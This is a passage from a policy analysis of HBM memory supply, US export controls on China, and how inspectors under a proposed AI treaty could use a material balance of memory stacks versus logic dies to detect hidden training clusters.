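The date for Hiroshima comes from fsignal, so it is less certain. The Singapore plant has stayed on schedule so far, since Micron had already promised in its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that it would contribute from 2027. According to CSIS, Samsung and SK Hynix each plan two more plants in South Korea, at a cost of over $500 billion, and SK Hynix also plans to build in the United States.

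A new DRAM plant will not necessarily make HBM. If Micron's Idaho plants do, the company will still have to ship their wafers abroad for stacking, which it does in Taiwan and will soon also do in Singapore.

### Converting an ordinary DRAM line

A company that already makes modern DRAM can convert part of a plant to HBM fairly quickly by keeping the existing line and adding machines for the 19 or so extra steps. Patel and colleagues identify the tools for the vertical connections as the main bottleneck. The company also needs somewhere to stack and test the dies, which can be in another country.

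Experienced producers have made such changes within about a year. In March 2024, Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* reported that SK Hynix was doubling its vertical-connection lines at Cheongju from the previous year's level and that Samsung was aiming for a 2.5-fold increase.

Converting DRAM production to HBM displaces more than 3 GB of conventional DRAM for every gigabyte of HBM, because HBM takes three times the wafer area per bit. In a country with few DRAM plants, a large conversion would leave a visible shortfall, but a small one might not. By the HBM3 figures, a thousand H100s need about 63 wafers' worth of dies with perfect yields, or roughly 100 with the losses in the earlier illustration, which is a tiny amount for a commercial plant.

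### How long a newcomer would take

Micron is the best recent example of a latecomer. It did not use vertical connections in any HBM generation up to HBM2, and it skipped standard HBM3. It began volume production of 8-layer HBM3E in its 2024 financial year and had about a fifth of the market by the end of 2025. In June 2026, Micron reported that its output of 12-layer HBM4 was growing twice as fast as its 12-layer HBM3E output had.

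But Micron was already one of the world's three leading DRAM makers and had sold an earlier product, HBM2E, so those two years leave out most of what a real newcomer would have to learn. Experience does not guarantee success either. Samsung had invested in vertical connections for years, yet according to fsignal, Nvidia did not approve it as a supplier until September 2025.

A company without competitive DRAM would have to develop that first, then the vertical connections and the stacking, and would probably need well over five years to reach commercial scale. This is a guess based on the Micron case, and the progress of China's producers is a better test of it.

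Micron can make HBM for Nvidia's newest accelerators without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The newest logic dies depend on EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But Micron's annual report describes 1-gamma as its first DRAM generation to use EUV, and Hsu lists the older 1-beta for its HBM4. Micron will need EUV for HBM4E, which it plans to make on 1-gamma from 2027, but a state that wanted only to hold a large model in memory could manage with an older generation.

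## What export controls on HBM have shown

Since the end of 2024, the United States has barred the sale of almost all HBM to Chinese companies. No treaty has put HBM under inspection, so this ban is the closest thing to a test of memory as a point of control. Chinese companies responded by stockpiling foreign HBM, finding ways around the ban, designing accelerators that use slower memory, and trying to make HBM themselves.

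### What the December 2024 rule covers

US rules from 2022 and 2023 restricted advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, but Chinese designers could still buy large amounts of HBM for their own chips. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, extended the controls to HBM. The bureau announced the rule on December 2 and gave exporters until December 31 to comply. Its stated aim was to slow China's efforts to produce its own advanced AI chips, which relied on imported HBM.

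The rule classifies a stack by its bandwidth per unit of area:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area in square millimetres

Designers could have evaded a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks. Shrinking a stack leaves its bandwidth density about the same, so this does not get around a density limit.

| Density (GB/s per mm²) | Sale of separate stacks to Chinese companies |
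|---|---|
| 2 or less | outside this control |
| above 2 but below 3.3 | needs a license, unless the sale meets the conditions of an exception |
| 3.3 or more | needs a license, which the bureau will normally refuse |

Every stack in production at the time was above 2. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* estimates about 3.1 for HBM2, which dates from 2016, and 3.7 to 4.6 for HBM2E, depending on the exact area of the stack. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that officials confirmed they meant to keep allowing HBM2, with strict checks on the buyer and the use. HBM2E and everything newer is effectively banned.

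This measure does not include capacity. The rule therefore does not cover high-capacity memory with low bandwidth, even though all of that capacity could be used to hold a model during training.

The ban also applies to Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a subsidiary in Vietnam cannot buy the stacks. It covers sales by Samsung and SK Hynix too, because they make their HBM with American equipment. Non-Chinese companies that operate in China can normally get a license.

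The HBM rule covers only stacks sold separately. Once a stack is in a package whose main function is processing, the package falls under the limits on AI chips, which depend on computing speed. A stack attached to a simple interface die still counts as memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets the conditions for the older stacks. The designer of the finished chip must buy the stacks directly, and they must go straight to the packaging plant. Unless the plant belongs to a company from the US or an approved country, it must return the finished chips to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it shipped. If the counts differ by more than 1%, the exporter must stop further shipments until it can explain the difference. If it can't, it has 60 days to report the difference.

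This is a small material balance, already written into law. The 1% margin looks tight. In the earlier illustration of packaging losses, 4% of eight-stack packages failed, so the numbers would match to within 1% only if the plant also returned the failed packages.

### The stockpile

According to Grunewald and Akula (2026), in AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, US officials signalled the controls for nine months before announcing them, and the deadline then gave Chinese companies another month to buy HBM.

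They are usually said to have bought 13 million stacks. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the final month, and that the rest came from other suppliers and by other routes. Grunewald and Akula attribute all 13 million to Samsung, with 6 million supplied before the announcement and 7 million after it. The first estimate seems more likely, since a teardown of Huawei's chips found memory from both SK Hynix and Samsung. Samsung had stock to sell because it had largely failed to get its HBM into Western accelerators.

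Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if nothing were lost. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and that 80% of packages work. Its calculation, with 16 GB per stack, runs as follows:

1. The 13 million stacks held 208 million GB, of which Huawei got about 166 million.
2. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made some 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs with 128 GB each. Including packaging losses, these used about 122 million GB.
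3. The remaining 45 million GB were enough for another 280,000 Ascend 910Cs.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile during 2026. Patel's team had expected it to run out by the end of 2025.

None of these quantities is an official finding. The physical evidence is TechInsights' teardown of the Ascend 910C, summarized in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. TechInsights found HBM2E from both Korean companies in the chip, although both say they stopped selling to Huawei after US controls in 2020. The teardown confirms that foreign stacks reached Huawei, presumably through other buyers, but not how many.

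### Diversion after the deadline

Grunewald and Akula describe reports that, in late 2024 and early 2025, several companies used the exemption for mounted memory to ship Samsung stacks to China inside lightly assembled products. The products looked compliant, but buyers could recover the memory from them. Patel's team, which publicized the practice, believed by September 2025 that it had stopped, because the sales of the companies involved had returned to normal.

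Based on conversations with people in the industry, Wang, Xie and Patel wrote in June 2026 that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3 through third countries (*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*). Epoch AI estimates that diverted memory would supply about 80,000 Huawei chips in 2026, by treating unusual rises in two distributors' revenue as HBM sales at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, and revenue can rise for other reasons.

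An agreement that counted every stack, mounted or not, would give smugglers less reason to disguise memory as part of another product. It would still have to address stacks transferred in countries outside the agreement.

### How much HBM China makes

China's main producer of DRAM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016 with backing from the city of Hefei. Estimates of its HBM output in 2026 differ widely, partly because of a confusion over units. Grunewald and Akula expected Chinese producers to make about 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each if 70% of packages work. The arithmetic is:

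7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 612,000

So the 7 million must be stacks. If they were single DRAM dies, eight to a stack, they would supply only about 77,000 accelerators.

Even if the 7 million figure counts stacks, it looks too high for 2026. Patel's team expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects CXMT and a smaller producer, XMC, to supply Huawei with enough HBM for about 240,000 chips with four 24 GB stacks each, or just under a million stacks in finished chips. In addition, about a quarter of CXMT's output would go to other customers.

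The growth of CXMT's production lines may explain the gap. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and they project 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. They estimate an overall yield of about 25% for 8-layer HBM3, based on a 35% wafer yield and a 70% stacking yield. If CXMT's dies are as large as SK Hynix's HBM3 dies, about 640 fit on a wafer, and each wafer yields about 20 good stacks. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would make about 7.2 million stacks a year. It might therefore reach the higher figure in 2027, but it spent most of 2026 far below that rate.

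CXMT is now moving to HBM3E. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that production had begun in small quantities. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a late October Reuters report that CXMT planned to start production for sale within two months, with only 20% to 30% of its chips working. About 70% of SK Hynix's chips work, so CXMT needs roughly two to three and a half times as much material for each good stack.

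As of late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026). EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon received samples of CXMT's HBM3E in October, and that production was still limited in early December. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production, which would put CXMT about three years behind Micron.

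### Huawei's own memory

Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use memory of its own design. It now ships accelerators with this memory but has not named the manufacturer. Its main accelerator for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, and the 950DT has up to 144 GB and 4 TB/s.

Epoch AI thinks the 950PR doesn't use HBM. In a picture that appears to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and the chip's low bandwidth suggests something closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones and thin laptops. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large amounts. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's 2026 production are below, and the last column shows the result of multiplying them.

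| Chip | Source of memory | Units | GB per chip | Total (million GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 128 | 96 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile | 430,000 | 128 | 55 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 96 | 23 |
| Ascend 950DT | diverted foreign HBM | 80,000 | 96 | 8 |

The exact mix is uncertain, but the total of 1.5 million agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report on Huawei's plans. If the table is roughly right, half of Huawei's accelerators and more than half of their memory capacity are not covered by a control on HBM.

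Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model processes existing text. Like pretraining, this stage needs less memory bandwidth than generating new text. The 950's logic is rated at 1 PFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. If its 16-bit speed is half that, as on Nvidia's H100-generation chips, the 950PR's balance point is about 310 FLOP per byte, close to the H100's 295. Low bandwidth alone would therefore not prevent pretraining on the 950PR, but it would hamper reinforcement learning much more.

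An inspector who relies on a register of HBM alone could therefore miss accelerators able to hold and train a large model. The draft treaty's broader term, "accelerator memory", would presumably cover them.

### H200 sales and other changes since 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified the rule in January 2025, but the rule's thresholds seem unchanged. The current text of the exception still has the limit of 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre and cites only the original rule. A temporary license lets foreign companies use Chinese factories for products they sell elsewhere. It covers HBM until December 31, 2026, unless the bureau extends it.

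US policy on finished accelerators changed much more. The Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and the January 2026 cap might let in up to a million. A million H200s would contain 141 million GB of HBM3E, about six times as much as the Chinese HBM in the table above. Selling the same stacks to a Chinese company on their own would be illegal.

Grunewald and Akula explain that the administration partly wanted to draw Chinese customers away from Huawei, and that withholding HBM helps by keeping Huawei's chips scarce and inferior. But Wccftech reported that Nvidia expected no revenue from China even with the H200 approved.

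In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened export controls with a rule restricting exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The rule concerns the use of accelerators abroad rather than the sale of memory.

### The case that the controls slowed Huawei

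Patel's team argued in 2025 that HBM had become the main limit on Huawei's production. SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, could supply enough logic dies for millions of accelerators. But without more foreign HBM, the team expected Huawei's output to fall from 805,000 accelerators in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026. With unlimited HBM, output could have exceeded 5 million. China's requests support this view. In trade talks, Chinese officials reportedly asked Washington to relax the HBM controls and did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

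The forecast was wrong about the total, since Huawei is on course to make about 1.5 million chips, but much more accurate about memory. Only 750,000 of those chips have HBM, slightly fewer than the roughly 800,000 Ascends Huawei made in 2025. The 240,000 with Chinese HBM are close to what Patel's team predicted from domestic supply. Huawei made up the difference with slower memory and foreign HBM stacks. In computing speed, Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 production at 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

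The figure of 5 million is a poor estimate of how many chips Huawei would have made without controls. At eight stacks each, those chips would have needed 40 million stacks. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million accelerators for 2026 need about 47 million, which is already about half of the world's supply. Because the market had sold out, Huawei could hardly have bought 40 million. The controls probably reduced Huawei's output, but by much less than a comparison with 5 million suggests.

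Software problems, which more HBM would not have solved, have also held Huawei back. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

### The case that they sped up Chinese HBM

CXMT has strong commercial reasons to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Wang and colleagues calculate that ordinary DRAM earns it higher margins, and it also takes far less wafer area per bit. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing describes how it will spend 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) and does not mention HBM. Yet Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, because they expect the government to press for it.

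CXMT's decision to start selling HBM3E at such low yields fits this account. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the decision to China's memory shortage and the limits on equipment imports. *20-30 % Yield* (Hüber), a German report on the same plan, adds that it could still be profitable, because Chinese customers want HBM and have few other sources. Without the ban, those customers could have bought better stacks from Samsung. The Next Platform predicted in 2024 that controls would only delay China, since it can afford to develop its own version of HBM.

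But it is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without the controls. China had been trying to build a self-sufficient chip industry for decades, and the worldwide shortage gives any government with a domestic DRAM maker a reason to want its own HBM.

The rule also makes production harder by restricting machines that etch the holes for a stack's vertical connections. It covers machines that can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, quickly and evenly enough for mass production. According to Epoch AI, the American company Lam Research is covered but its Japanese rival Tokyo Electron is not, because the rule exempts companies from countries with similar controls of their own. The controls also leave out many of the tools for thinning and bonding. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis according to which CXMT had stockpiled enough equipment to last through 2026 or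 2027 and would run into obstacles after that.

The two cases are compatible. The controls seem to have reduced the number of accelerators Huawei could make in 2025 and 2026 while giving CXMT guaranteed customers for a product it could not yet make well. Whether China gains in the long run depends on how fast its yields improve. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, but Huawei makes only 12% to 18% as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

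### From export controls to inspections

Export controls can hold back an industry and still let through far more memory than a secret training run needs. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028. This would cost over $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI regards as implausible. At the same price, enough HBM to train a trillion-parameter model, with 30% of the memory set aside, would cost about $340,000. That is about 1,430 stacks of 16 GB, or one in every 9,000 in the Chinese stockpile. They would supply 179 Ascend 910Cs, which could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven months at 40% utilization. Slower growth at Huawei therefore doesn't show that a control on HBM could prevent a run of this size.

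The leaks do not prove that inspections would fail, either. China never accepted the US limits and had no duty to declare its memory. Outsiders had to estimate production from company revenues, a prospectus and a few dismantled chips, and their estimates for one year differed by a factor of three or more. Inspectors could check wafer counts against test records inside CXMT's plants and ask Samsung for the names of its customers, which analysts had to guess.

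An agreement that bound all sides would also give states less reason to pay for a domestic HBM industry with yields of 20% to 30%, if they could buy HBM openly for declared uses. A state that expected the agreement to collapse might still pay for one. CXMT's plans show that even a company will accept such yields when supply is short enough.

Advance notice would be a bigger problem for a treaty than it was for the US rule. The US government could in principle have imposed the ban the day it announced it, but states negotiate treaties over years, in view of anyone who might want to stockpile. So producers would need to start preserving their sales records when talks begin.

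## Whether counting HBM is easier than counting logic chips

Inspectors with complete factory and sales records could compare the number of HBM stacks or logic dies ever made with the number they can find. Nearly all leading accelerators need both, so a reliable count of either would limit how many accelerators a state could hide. The advantage of counting HBM is that almost all of it goes into AI chips. The main weakness is that an accelerator always needs a logic die but can use other kinds of memory.

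### What existing proposals would monitor

Article VI of the draft treaty covers chip production. In their notes on it, Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring start with HBM production, logic die fabrication, the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly, and key inputs such as EUV machines. They also expect inspectors to recognize today's AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity. If monitoring proved infeasible, they would consider banning production of all new AI chips, but inspectors would still have to check that the plants had closed or made only other products.

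The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* recommend more caution about selling chip-making equipment than about selling chips. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a country could join the treaty, use the equipment to build a chip industry, and then withdraw.

Many other proposals include some monitoring of production. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them and find that six, including the one by Scher and Thiergart, would track chips from production onward and three would have inspectors visit chip plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks, one of which is to confirm that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. It is concerned with uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, many more chips than the memory minimum for most models.

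Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that strict governance of even one part of AI's supply chain can be useful. Counting a single component rests on roughly the same assumption. A 2025 United Nations brief on verification lists memory and operations per second among the things that make computing resources measurable.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) has the most detailed plan for the factories. Aarne and Petrie want AI chips to carry a secure processor that can prove what the chip has been doing, and most of their safeguards protect the production of that processor. Cameras and staff from each major bloc would monitor the plants, and components would travel in tamper-evident packaging. They also propose registering AI chips, data centers, chip plants and manufacturing equipment, with random inspections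 of each.

START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, set a precedent for keeping inspectors at a factory permanently by providing for continuous monitoring of specific facilities. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests the same for chip plants, where inspectors could also examine a sample of chips partway through production.

Nobody seems to have proposed HBM as the main point of control. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, mentions HBM and EUV machines as inputs from a handful of suppliers, and considers tracking new chips much easier than tracking those already sold. But Barnett, like Scher's team, treats HBM as one part of the supply chain. The comparison with logic dies below is therefore new, and its calculations are illustrations rather than published results.

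### How a material balance would work

A material balance compares what producers have made with what inspectors can find. For HBM, it sets a limit on the number of hidden accelerators:

undeclared accelerators ≤ (stacks made − scrap − stock − stacks in declared accelerators) ÷ stacks per accelerator

Nvidia's expected production for 2026 needs about 47 million stacks, roughly half the world's supply, so world output for the year is about 95 million. Suppose inspectors confirm that 4 million of these were scrapped, 15 million are in warehouses or on their way through packaging, and 75.6 million are in accelerators they have located. The remaining 400,000 stacks could supply at most 50,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The number of such accelerators could also be zero, because workers may have miscounted the stacks or thrown them away without recording it.

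How many accelerators a given number of stacks could supply depends heavily on how many stacks each accelerator uses. Amazon's Trainium3 has only four, so the same 400,000 stacks would supply 100,000 of them. Inspectors should divide the total number of stacks by the smallest number per accelerator that a cheat could plausibly use. They also need to account for each type of stack separately, since an HBM2E stack may hold 16 GB and an HBM4 stack 36 GB.

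A cheat could hide missing stacks by reporting too few made, or too many scrapped, in stock or installed. Inspectors can check SK Hynix's HBM4 output against the number of base dies TSMC delivers to it. They can also recount the stacks in warehouses and seal the warehouses. Aarne and Petrie say a trusted facility should destroy failed devices, and that rule would work equally well for scrapped memory.

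Installed stacks are harder to check, because nobody can open every accelerator. A packaging plant might put a dummy stack in some packages and keep the real one. Aarne and Petrie give a formula for how likely a random sample is to catch this kind of fraud:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share examined)^(number of altered devices)

If inspectors examine one device in a thousand and 1,000 are altered, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one. (In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie mistakenly call this the chance of finding none.) A plant that took one stack from each package would have to alter 80,000 packages to collect as many stacks as 10,000 B200s contain, and the sample would almost certainly include some of them. But the 84 B200s that can hold a trillion-parameter model in training contain only 672 stacks, and a plant that took that many would have about an even chance of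 escaping detection.

### How precise the count has to be

The table compares three hidden clusters with all AI chips shipped by the end of 2025, which have 70 million TB/s of memory bandwidth in total, and with a year's output of HBM stacks. The largest cluster could repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days.

| Hidden cluster | Stacks | Share of all bandwidth shipped | Share of one year's stacks |
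|---|---|---|---|
| 84 B200s | 672 | 0.001% | 0.0007% |
| 10,000 B200s | 80,000 | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| 64,000 B200s | 512,000 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

A balance can reveal a hidden cluster only if its total error is smaller than the amount of HBM in the cluster. The next table shows how many accelerators, at eight stacks each, could go undetected for gaps of different sizes in the accounts.

| Gap in the accounts | Stacks | Accelerators |
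|---|---|---|
| Range of Epoch AI's estimate of bandwidth shipped | 7 million | 875,000 |
| An error of one percentage point in a 70% yield | 1.4 million | 170,000 |
| Scrap, if 4% of packages fail | 3.8 million | 475,000 |
| The 1% margin in the US license exception | 950,000 | 119,000 |
| Eight weeks' output passing through packaging | 14.6 million | 1.8 million |
| Foreign stacks that China bought before the US ban | 13 million | 1.6 million |

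The range on Epoch AI's estimate of bandwidth shipped is narrow enough for following the industry but about 90 times too wide to reveal 10,000 B200s. Inspectors inside the plants would count much more accurately, because HBM stacks are separate objects with serial numbers. They should count finished stacks after the final test rather than infer output from wafers, since even a small error in the assumed yield would hide a very large cluster.

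Scrap is a harder problem, because a large packaging plant always has many real losses among which it could hide false ones. If the true failure rate were 4.0% and plants reported 4.1%, they could keep 95,000 stacks, enough for nearly 12,000 accelerators. Inspectors would therefore have to see the scrap as well as the records.

Stacks in transit cause a different problem. HBM enters packaging about eight weeks, and sometimes as many as 16, before the finished accelerator is sold. If inspectors counted stacks at the memory plants in January and accelerators in data centers in March, the two counts would differ by millions even if no one had cheated. Inspectors would have to count everywhere on the same day or track serial numbers.

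Chip designers also keep large stocks. In January 2026 Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of partly finished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of this inventory to AI chips and assumes the raw materials for them are mainly HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, 75% of the raw materials would be about 190 million GB of HBM, enough for 660,000 B300s. Nvidia also reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the start of the year.

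All of these gaps can be narrowed for stacks made after an agreement takes effect, but for older stacks inspectors would depend on whatever records survive. The evidence on smuggling suggests that a census based on chip makers' records would not achieve very high coverage as easily as Aarne and Petrie expect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, many times the share that inspectors would need to find.

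One of the cases behind that estimate resembles a material balance that did not close. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China. But the gap was about five times the size of a 10,000-chip cluster, and it occurred at a single customer whose purchases Nvidia could look up.

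Counting HBM at the factories would not have revealed any missing chips in this case, because every stack had gone into a genuine accelerator and the accelerators went missing later. "Stacks in declared accelerators" therefore has to mean stacks in accelerators that inspectors have located, not just ones that somebody bought. Neither counting memory nor counting logic dies can replace tracking finished chips to their owners.

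Inspectors might be able to keep the error for new production to 0.1% a year if they had access to every plant, watched scrap being destroyed and linked the serial numbers of stacks to those of accelerators. At today's output, that would limit undeclared production to about 12,000 accelerators a year, which is still far too many to rule out a cluster near the memory minimum. The uncertainty about older stock would shrink only as those chips wore out or became obsolete.

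### HBM and logic dies compared

| | HBM | Advanced logic dies |
|---|---|---|
| Main producers | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | TSMC, with about 90% |
| Main locations | South Korea, Japan and Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Share that the four leading US designers took in 2025 | over 90% by value | about 12% |
| Number in one B200 | 8 stacks | 2 dies |
| Need for EUV machines | can do without | needed for the newest dies |
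| Possible substitutes in an accelerator | ordinary, graphics or on-chip memory | none |

Logic chip production is more concentrated than HBM production. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support. Counting HBM would therefore take more inspectors, and there would be more places where the count could go wrong. The difference is fairly small, though, since a treaty organization that could watch three plants could presumably watch ten.

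A much larger share of HBM than of logic dies goes into AI chips, as Epoch AI's figures for the four designers show. An inspector in an HBM plant can therefore treat nearly every stack as part of an AI chip, while an inspector at TSMC has to pick out AI dies from a much larger output of dies.

If a wafer yields 50 good logic dies of the size Nvidia uses, a secret order of 10,000 B200s, which have two dies each, would need 400 wafers. That is about one in every 8,000 wafers that the world's advanced logic plants produced in 2025. The memory for those B200s would take at least 1,000 wafers, even with perfect yields, and would come from a smaller and more uniform supply. A secret order for memory would therefore be harder to hide among other production.

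However, this advantage should shrink. Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of advanced logic as chips such as Rubin move to TSMC's 3 nm process. Logic dies are also easy to identify. Scher's team points out that AI chips and phone chips from the same plant look quite different, and a die designed for a B200 has no use in a phone. Standard HBM stacks, by contrast, can go into many companies' accelerators, so one can infer little about a stack's destination from its type. Custom base dies would make stacks easier to trace.

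Finished logic dies are also easier to count, because there are fewer of them. Ten thousand B200s contain 20,000 logic dies but 80,000 HBM stacks, which contain 640,000 DRAM dies. Outsiders can also estimate logic production better than HBM production. TSMC publishes its revenue from each manufacturing process, which analysts can divide by the price of a wafer. HBM producers don't consistently report their HBM revenue, so Epoch AI has to divide one producer's estimated revenue by its estimated market share.

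Estimates of HBM and logic chip production are both far from accurate enough for a material balance. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3 nm wafers in each quarter of 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, possibly because Epoch AI assumes a constant price per wafer. For either count, access to the factories matters far more than whether the chips are logic or memory.

Existing stocks make both HBM and logic chip counts less reliable. Accelerators already in use contain both components, so smuggling an accelerator removes both from the counts. Unpackaged HBM stacks are probably a bigger problem than unpackaged logic dies, because the shortage gave companies a reason to buy HBM early and Chinese companies had already stockpiled it. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might also stockpile finished chips, which neither count could prevent unless it began before the agreement.

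### Secret production and host states

A country with a DRAM industry has a head start in making HBM secretly, and it does not need EUV machines to do so. At CXMT's estimated yields for HBM3, a wafer would produce about 20 good stacks, so the 80,000 stacks for a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would take about 4,000 wafers. That is about four days' production at the rate analysts projected for CXMT at the end of 2026.

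Advanced logic chips are harder to make from scratch than HBM, mainly because the newest processes depend on EUV machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can currently build a covert plant for frontier AI chips, because it would have to be too large and complex. Simpler plants might be enough as dangerous models come to need less computing, but even those would be larger and easier to find than the data centers using their chips.

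Their conclusion applies to hidden plants. It does not rule out hidden production at known plants, where an HBM count seems more vulnerable. Inspectors would have to watch every modern DRAM plant for the extra machines that HBM requires. SMIC could likewise make older types of AI logic chips at plants that also serve other customers. A state with both industries, such as China, could try to evade both counts at once.

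Inspecting the two industries would also require the cooperation of different governments. Most of the world's advanced logic comes from Taiwan, which few states formally recognize, so a treaty would need a special arrangement to send inspectors there. HBM inspections would need consent from South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, and soon from Singapore for Micron's new plant. If South Korea refused, inspectors would lose access to SK Hynix and Samsung, which together make nearly four-fifths of the HBM supply. If Taiwan refused, they would lose access to almost all advanced logic production and most packaging.

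The draft treaty gives these governments a reason to agree. Members could sell AI chips and manufacturing equipment to one another but not to outsiders, so a chip-producing country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. Companies might still object because inspectors would learn their yields, which would be useful to rivals. South Korea's two HBM producers compete directly, and each would want assurance that the other would not see its test records.

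### When each count is most useful

Focusing on HBM would be particularly attractive if states wanted to stop all production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a halt feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. Stopping HBM production would affect little besides AI, whereas stopping all advanced logic would also end the supply of new phones and computers, so inspectors would have to let the logic plants run and check what they made. With HBM, inspectors could seal the machines that make its vertical connections and leave the ordinary DRAM lines running, which is simpler than counting tens of millions of stacks.

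The current shortage also helps, because a plant that diverted stacks would have to leave a customer's order unfilled, and the customer might complain or at least have records of the missing delivery. This advantage is temporary, because in a surplus a plant could divert unsold stacks without missing a delivery.

Counting logic chips measures arithmetic capacity, the resource that usually determines the minimum number of chips needed to train a leading model. If inspectors know how many AI logic dies exist, they can calculate the most arithmetic a hidden project could do, whatever memory it used. To calculate that limit from a count of HBM, they must assume that every hidden logic die needs HBM beside it.

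### Accelerators without HBM

Some AI chips already do without HBM. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) describes Rubin CPX, a chip Nvidia announced in September 2025 for processing existing text. It has 128 GB of GDDR7, the latest graphics memory, which costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. Its bandwidth is only 2 TB/s, but it was designed to do 20 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, 60% as many as Rubin. It also uses a conventional package with no interposer, so neither an HBM count nor a count at TSMC's advanced packaging plants would include it.

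In principle, Rubin CPX could do pretraining. Training batches contain millions of tokens, and only about 2,500 would have to share each reading of the weights to keep the chip's logic busy in 4-bit arithmetic. However, activations would add to the memory traffic, and the chip has no fast NVLink connections to other chips. Patel and colleagues also think Nvidia probably gave up some higher-precision circuits to make room for 4-bit ones. No large model is publicly known to have been trained on it.

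Ordinary graphics cards are slower, but Yang's team trained a 35-billion-parameter model on four of them in its offloading tests. Patel and colleagues put the newer RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 at about 20% of a B200's speed. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would take about 640 cards instead of 128 B200s, if both achieved the same utilization. The real number would be higher because the links between the cards are slower.

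LPDDR is a larger gap because Huawei already uses something like it on a large scale. If the Ascend 950PR's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, about 288,000 of these chips could match 64,000 B200s at equal utilization. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 of them in 2026, which would be more than enough for a run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days without any HBM. Nobody has shown that a training run of this size would work on the 950PR, and DeepSeek's difficulties with earlier Ascends suggest it would not be easy.

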